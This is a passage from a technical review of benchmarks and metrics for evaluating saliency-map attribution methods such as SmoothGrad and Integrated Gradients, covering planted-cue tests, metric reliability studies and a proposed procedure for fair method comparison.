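The choice of baseline mattered even more for Integrated Gradients. Its mass accuracy was 0.71 with the average colour of the training images as the baseline, but only 0.27 with a black baseline, well below the raw gradient. One likely reason is that the scenes have a grey background, and a grey baseline suppresses attribution to grey pixels just as a black baseline does for black pixels. This could explain why 97% of the method's attribution fell on the shapes as a group, but not how the method picked out the right shape, which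 is the harder part of the test.

Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the marked regions leave out shadows, which the network could use to recognise a shape. They also found that all the methods in the table scored higher when the network was very confident, so some of the attribution outside the target may reflect the network's uncertainty about which object matters.

### Cues that the network must use

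Zhou and colleagues made it almost impossible for a network to succeed without the planted cue. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the bird in a photograph no longer helped predict its label. They then picked one of the two labels and altered every image that had it, for example by adding a watermark, blurring the edges or dimming the centre. Without the cue, a network can only guess, and its chance of labelling at least 190 of 200 test images correctly is less than 1 in $10^{43}$.

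In general, if they keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, the expected accuracy without the cue is at most

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

Any accuracy reliably above $p^*$ must come from the cue. This is a stronger guarantee than a perfect correlation, because the network has no other way to find the answer.

Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all the attribution should fall in the altered area. None of the five methods tested, which included the raw gradient and SmoothGrad with 50 copies and 15% noise, achieved this consistently. The best method, SHAP, uses a technique from game theory for dividing credit among players to divide it among pixels. It placed an average of 69% of the attribution in the altered area when that area covered 40% of the image, where a random map would place about 40%. For most methods and cues, the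 share of attribution on the cue rose little or erratically as a network learned to use it.

A network can rely on the absence of a cue. If only one label comes with a watermark, the network may predict the other label because the watermark is absent, and a correct map then highlights a patch that looks empty. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the correct region to include every place where the watermark could appear. The methods they tested often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent, so a map can mislead people about why a network predicted the label without one.

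SmoothGrad's noise may also hide faint cues from the network. In one experiment, the weakest dimming was 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than the 15% noise that SmoothGrad added to each pixel. A network can still detect a dim area by combining many pixels, but one trained on clean images may not do so reliably. Checking that the smoothed model still predicts the same class is therefore especially important when cues are faint.

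### Birds built from parts

FunnyBirds is a set of artificial images of birds assembled from parts. Because the parts define the classes, researchers know which combinations are enough to identify a bird. They can also remove a part and measure how the network responds. The importance a saliency map assigns to a part is the sum of the attribution values inside it.

Myana and colleagues used three groups of criteria from the benchmark. Completeness covers whether the parts marked as important are enough for the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether the map avoids parts the network ignores. Correctness compares the ranking of the parts with the drop in the class score when each one is removed. Contrastivity tests whether the attribution moves to the right parts when one asks about a different class. Higher is better throughout:

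| Network and method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.862 | 0.590 | 0.980 |
| ResNet-50, SmoothGrad | 0.810 | 0.545 | 0.873 |
| VGG16, Integrated Gradients | 0.945 | 0.670 | 0.920 |
| VGG16, SmoothGrad | 0.847 | 0.709 | 0.903 |
| ViT-B, Integrated Gradients | 0.883 | 0.650 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B, SmoothGrad | 0.857 | 0.780 | 0.856 |

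Integrated Gradients scores best on completeness and contrastivity for all three networks, but SmoothGrad scores best on correctness for VGG16 and ViT-B. The ranking also differs between the criteria within completeness. On ViT-B, removing the parts that SmoothGrad marked as important changed the prediction more often than removing those marked by Integrated Gradients (88% against 85%), but keeping only the marked parts preserved the prediction less often for SmoothGrad (83% against 86%). On VGG16, SmoothGrad marked as important about 18% of the parts that the network ignored, compared with 3% for Integrated Gradients.

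The correctness scores look better than they are because the benchmark converts a rank correlation $\rho$ into $(1+\rho)/2$, so a score of 0.5 means no correlation. SmoothGrad's 0.545 on ResNet-50 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.09, while its 0.780 on ViT-B corresponds to 0.56. This large difference between networks makes a general ranking of the two methods hard to defend.

The comparison leaves out the raw gradient, so it can't show what smoothing changed. It would also be a weak test of spatial noise, because summing over a part also smooths the map. Suppose a part has 400 pixels with an average value of 0.2 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is a very poor guide to the average, but the sum is about 80 with a typical error of 20. A speckled map and a clean one could therefore get nearly the same scores.

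### How far do the results carry over?

Even when the network certainly needs the cue, the cue's location gives only part of a correct map. It shows which area should matter, but not how to divide the attribution within that area, and a nonzero gradient elsewhere can still be accurate. For example, a score might have a derivative of 1 at each of 1,000 cue pixels and ±0.02 at each of the other 49,176 pixels. The raw gradient describes this model perfectly, yet its mass accuracy is only 0.50. Random changes of 0.1 per pixel would typically move the score by 3.2 if made to the cue and by 0.4 if made to all the other pixels. Zhou and colleagues judge maps by which features produce the network's accuracy, and a map can fail that test while correctly describing how tiny changes to the image affect the score.

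Maps from artificial tasks may also have more or less speckle than maps from real classifiers. The CLEVR-XAI network processes images with only four convolutional layers, and the scenes have plain backgrounds. SmoothGrad's effect on expected frequency showed that how much it changes a map depends heavily on the network, so a gain on CLEVR-XAI may not recur on a large photograph classifier. *AttributionLab* (2023), which proposes a fully synthetic test, concedes that such settings may look primitive next to real data sets and the networks trained on them, but defends them as controlled environments for checking methods before deployment.

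Yang and Kim similarly expect a method that fails an easy test to fail harder ones too, though they don't claim that a method that does well on BAM will be right about natural images. Their expectation is reasonable for gross errors, such as highlighting an object that the network doesn't need. It is less convincing for denoising, because a method designed to remove speckle can't show much benefit on a network whose maps have little of it. An evaluator could check for this problem by measuring the spatial noise of the raw gradient on both the planted task and the real one. If the amounts are very different, the planted result is weak evidence of how well the method will clean the real maps.

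Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining the real model, developers train a network that must use a known cue and check whether their chosen method finds it. Using the real model's architecture and the same kind of images, as a hospital could do with its own scans, would keep the speckle closer to that of the real maps. The developers should fix the noise level and the number of copies on one set of cues, then test the method on others, including faint ones, which people are most likely to miss without a map.

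## Do the measures agree, and how should methods be compared?

On each of the same eleven networks, SmoothGrad beat Integrated Gradients on object overlap but lost to it on insertion and deletion. Conflicts like this have led researchers to test the measures themselves. Without a correct map to compare against, they can't directly check whether a measure is valid (measures what it is supposed to), but they can check whether it is reliable (gives consistent results). A reliable measure may still not be valid. For example, counting the bright pixels in a map gives the same answer every time but doesn't show whether the model uses those pixels.

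### Rankings that change from image to image

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and scored its saliency maps for all 10,000 test images. They compared the raw gradient, Gradient × Input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the class score backwards through the network. They used an edge detector and random pixel orders as controls.

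Two of their tests replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked. A third test changed one pixel at a time and correlated the drop in the model's confidence with the pixel's attribution value.

The results depended heavily on these choices. When the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first, Gradient × Input scored best with the average colour as the fill, and SHAP scored best with random colours. When the lowest-ranked pixels were replaced first, Gradient × Input scored worst and the edge detector was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge map ranks flat areas lowest, and painting over those areas removes little evidence.

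They also measured how consistently each test ranked the methods from image to image, using Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. The highest value was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often expect.

That threshold is stricter than it sounds. With only two methods and many images, if the better one wins on a share $p$ of the images, the formula reduces to $\alpha=(2p-1)^2$:

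| Images on which the better method wins | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 85% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.64 |

A method that wins on 60% of 10,000 images is almost certainly better on average by this test, even though $\alpha$ is close to zero. The confidence intervals for average scores were very narrow. The low $\alpha$ values are therefore a problem mainly for someone who has to trust a single map, such as a doctor looking at one scan.

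The weak agreement between tests is more serious when comparing methods. For a given saliency method, the single-pixel test and the test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first had correlations of 0.00 to 0.34 across images. Even when two tests differed only in what replaced the removed pixels, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.77.

These results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them to illustrate what can go wrong. The fill doesn't always matter this much. Elisha and colleagues tried blurring, noise and several other fills in their removal tests and found the same trends each time.

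### Disturbing the model to test the measure

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) tested ten measures with a framework called MetaQuantus. It first makes changes to the image or the network's weights that are too small to alter the prediction. A reliable measure should then give similar scores and rank the saliency methods in the same order as before. MetaQuantus next makes changes large enough to alter the prediction. The scores should then change, and the maps should score worse. The overall score is the average of these four criteria and runs from 0 to 1.

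The table shows nine of the measures on ImageNet. The last two columns are for changes to the image, and the bottom row is a measure that gives every map the same score.

| Measure | Overall score | Same ranks after a small change | Worse score after a large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping (a deletion test) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Weight randomisation | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Gini index | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
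| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Entropy of contributions | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Pointing game | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Same number for every map | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

Faithfulness correlation scores slightly lower than the useless measure. After a change of at most 0.001 per pixel, a method kept its rank only 34% of the time, and with three methods, random guessing would give 33%. Some of this instability may be sampling error, because the measure replaces random groups of pixels. Using more groups could make it steadier.

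The pointing game has a different weakness. Hedström and colleagues suggest that when the object fills much of the image, a map's brightest pixel can land on it by chance, even after a large disturbance. The pointing game also records only a hit or a miss, so a map that missed before the disturbance can't score worse afterwards.

The framework's assumption that maps should get worse when the model breaks doesn't hold for every measure. When the researchers made large random changes to the weights, the maps became less stable, as measured by maximum sensitivity, in only 2% of cases. This is good evidence against treating stability as a sign of quality, but it doesn't mean stability was measured badly.

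Hedström and colleagues emphasise that a reliable measure isn't necessarily valid. Neither they nor Tomsett and colleagues included SmoothGrad, so these studies don't show which measures are most reliable for denoised maps.

### Why the noise score agrees with two stability measures

The most direct evidence for denoised maps is in the appendix to the ERIG paper. Myana and colleagues calculated rank correlations between LINV, which rises as the estimated noise in a map falls, and their other measures. They used the average results of six methods on six ImageNet networks. A positive correlation means the measures tend to favour the same maps.

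| Compared with LINV | All six methods | Without ERIG |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sensitivity and local Lipschitz estimate | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.84 to 0.89 |
| Relative input stability | 0.52 to 0.55 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Five concentration measures | 0.36 to 0.66 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

Myana and colleagues take the high correlations as support for using LINV as a low-compute substitute for stability measurements. But they also note that LINV and the first two stability measures depend on the size of the map's values, while relative input stability doesn't.

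Shared dependence on scale could produce the whole pattern. Let $s$ be the typical size of a map's values, $\sigma$ its estimated noise and $\mathrm{MS}$ its maximum sensitivity:

$$\log\sigma=\log s+u,\qquad \log\mathrm{MS}=\log s+v$$

$u$ and $v$ describe the noise and the sensitivity relative to the size of the map. If they are unrelated and typically vary by a factor of 2, while $s$ varies by a factor of 10, the correlation between the two left-hand sides is about 0.92. This correlation disappears once every map has the same size.

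The published results for ResNet101 fit this explanation. Leaving out ERIG, the five remaining methods rank as follows, with 1 the best:

| Method | LINV-C | Maximum sensitivity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| IDGI | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Guided IG | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The rank correlation with LINV-C is 0.8 for maximum sensitivity but −0.5 for relative input stability. Five methods on one network are too few for a firm conclusion. Irregular gradients could also cause both noise and instability, as Myana and colleagues argue. Rescaling the saved maps to the same size and recalculating the correlations would show how much of the agreement remains.

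### One change with opposite results

Comparisons between published methods usually involve several differences at once. Myana and colleagues avoided this when they restored the gradient's sign in ERIG and kept everything else the same. These are the results for all six networks:

| Network | Object overlap | Pixel accuracy | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.162 → 0.251 | 0.658 → 0.524 | 0.489 → 0.311 |
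| EfficientNet | 0.109 → 0.227 | 0.598 → 0.510 | 0.452 → 0.411 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.162 → 0.217 | 0.652 → 0.528 | 0.412 → 0.311 |
| ViT-Base | 0.120 → 0.184 | 0.705 → 0.513 | 0.693 → 0.412 |
| EVA-02 | 0.132 → 0.190 | 0.705 → 0.523 | 0.591 → 0.421 |
| DeiT3 | 0.118 → 0.248 | 0.664 → 0.493 | 0.732 → 0.436 |

Object overlap improved on every network, while insertion scores fell by 0.04 to 0.30. If only one of these measures were reported, the choice of measure would determine whether the change looked like an improvement or a mistake.

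Myana and colleagues explain that an object pushes the score in a consistent direction along the path, while the background's effect keeps changing sign and cancels out. They recommend the signed version for finding objects.

The drop in pixel accuracy suggests another explanation. Take a random map in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. At each threshold $t$, its mask contains a random share $1-t$ of the pixels. If the object covers a share $q$ of the image, the expected overlap is about

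$$\frac{q(1-t)}{q+(1-t)-q(1-t)}$$

On ResNet101, maps that highlight almost nothing have a pixel accuracy of about 0.63, so the objects cover roughly 37% of the image. Averaged over the same 19 thresholds, the random map would have an overlap of about 0.25 and a pixel accuracy of 0.50, while the signed ERIG map scored 0.251 and 0.524.

The random map would also have more overlap than all six methods in the main comparison, the best of which scored 0.162. Its evenly spread values make the masks large, which raises its score. Variation in object size would lower that score somewhat. The signed map may still locate objects better than chance, but its gain in overlap is evidence of that only if it also scores higher than a random map with the same distribution of values.

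### A procedure for comparing methods

To compare methods fairly, researchers should first state whether the map is meant to describe the original network at this image, the smoothed model, or the evidence in the image, and which question about the classification they are using it to answer. Elisha and colleagues propose separate tests for maps that explain one class and maps that compare two, because removing a pixel can lower both classes' scores without changing the difference between them. Researchers should also choose one main measure in advance. Otherwise, they can emphasise whichever measure favours the new method.

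The maps then need the same treatment of signs and colour channels, the same clipping percentile and a common scale. Hedström and colleagues divided every map by the square root of its average squared value, which prevents small values from counting as low noise. Subtracting the average first is better for noise and stability scores. Infidelity is an exception to rescaling because it is calculated from attribution values in their original units.

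Researchers should choose the noise level and the number of noisy copies on one set of images and compare the methods on another. If ten settings are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the highest measured score will be about 1.5 standard errors above the true score on average. Testing on new images removes this bias. Every method should also get the same number of tuning attempts.

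A method can also score better because it uses more computation. In the main ERIG comparison, the path methods computed 200 gradients per map and SmoothGrad only 50, which doubled SmoothGrad's sampling error compared with using 200. Combining methods multiplies the number of gradients, so 50 noisy copies with 20 path steps each require 1,000. The main comparison should give every method the same number of gradients, and a plot of score against number of gradients would show whether a method is better or just uses more computation.

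Finally, the paper should report the difference between two methods on each image, not just each method's average. Suppose two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.25 across 400 images and a correlation of 0.9, and one method is better by 0.02 on average. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a 95% interval of −0.015 to 0.055 for the difference. Using the paired differences gives 0.009 to 0.031, which excludes zero. Myana and colleagues show that the middle halves of the score distributions for ERIG and its strongest competitor overlap substantially on the fidelity measures, but this would also happen if one method were slightly better on every image. Adding images narrows the interval only for the network tested, so generalising the result requires testing several networks.

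### Control maps

Some maps can score well on a measure without explaining anything. Including them as controls shows how much of a method's score depends on explaining the model.

| Control | What a good score would reveal |
|---|---|
| The same value for every pixel | The measure rewards a map with no information |
| The method's own map with its pixels shuffled | The distribution of values is enough, whatever their positions |
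| An edge map of the photograph | Outlines are enough, without using the network |
| A plain blur of the raw gradient | Averaging neighbouring pixels is enough |

Shuffling the method's own map is better than generating random values because it keeps the same Gini index and share of pixels above each threshold. For insertion and deletion, the program should break the constant map's ties at random. Otherwise, it may insert or delete pixels from top to bottom, which is a poor test if the objects are usually in the middle.

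### What toolkits and the reporting checklist add

Quantus is an open-source library that groups evaluation measures into faithfulness, robustness, localisation, randomisation, complexity and tests of formal axioms. Hedström and colleagues used it for all ten measures in their study. Shared code prevents accidental differences between papers, but researchers still have to choose settings such as the fill and the number of pixels to remove. MetaQuantus can help with that choice by testing each setting's reliability on the researcher's own network. OpenXAI, another open-source toolkit, combines measures with data sets and trained models, but it mainly covers tabular data, so it is less useful for saliency maps.

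A toolkit can't determine whether a map is suited to the question a researcher wants to answer. To address this, Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey provides a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attribution methods. Researchers are expected to report the assumptions behind a map, which the survey organises into five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference the method compares the input with, which path it follows, how it perturbs the input, and which quantity it passes back through the network. The essential choices are the noise distribution for SmoothGrad and the baseline and path for Integrated Gradients.

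Reporting these choices helps separate errors from differences in definition. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of those explanations may have been wrong, but others may have been correct under different definitions. The checklist complements the comparison procedure but can't replace it, since researchers could state every assumption and still tune their method on the test images.

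### SmoothGrad against a plain blur

Unlike SmoothGrad, a plain blur averages the gradients of neighbouring pixels in one image, so it needs only one backward pass. Both methods smooth the map, but the resulting maps can differ.

If a model sums $x_i+0.1\sin(50x_i)$ over all pixels, the raw gradients in a flat area where all pixels have brightness 0 are all 6. Blurring leaves them at 6, while signed SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 gives about 1, the average slope. For a linear model whose weights alternate between 1 and −1, SmoothGrad returns the correct weights, while a wide blur of the signed gradient gives almost zero.

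To find out whether SmoothGrad or a blurred gradient better ranks the pixels that a real network uses, a researcher could make insertion minus deletion the main measure and choose two fills in advance. On 200 images, they would try four noise levels for SmoothGrad and four widths for the blur, treating signs the same way for both. They would then compare the chosen settings on 1,000 new images. SmoothGrad would use 50 gradients per image and the blur would use only one, because repeating the same gradient adds nothing. This is an exception to giving both methods equal compute, so the paper should report how much each used. The researcher could also set the blur width to match the normalised noise score of SmoothGrad's maps, which would show whether smoothness alone explains the result.

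The researcher should also decide beforehand how large a difference matters, for example 0.02. If both methods beat the controls other than the blur itself, the 95% interval for SmoothGrad's score minus the blur's could lead to these conclusions:

- An interval entirely above 0.02 supports SmoothGrad, because averaging over noisy images improves the ranking in a way that blurring doesn't.
- An interval entirely between −0.02 and 0.02 supports the blur, because it does practically as well with one gradient instead of 50.
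- An interval entirely below −0.02 supports the blur more strongly, because it also ranks the pixels better.
- Any other interval leaves the choice open, and the researcher needs more images.

The same test wouldn't be fair if the target were the smoothed model, since signed SmoothGrad estimates that model's gradient by definition.

Muzellec and colleagues' results suggest that a blurred raw gradient and SmoothGrad could score similarly. Their frequency filter works much like a blur, and the filtered raw gradient scored higher than unfiltered SmoothGrad on two of the three networks and slightly lower on the third. But they tuned the filter for the score they reported, which would favour the filtered gradient unless they tuned SmoothGrad's noise level in the same way.
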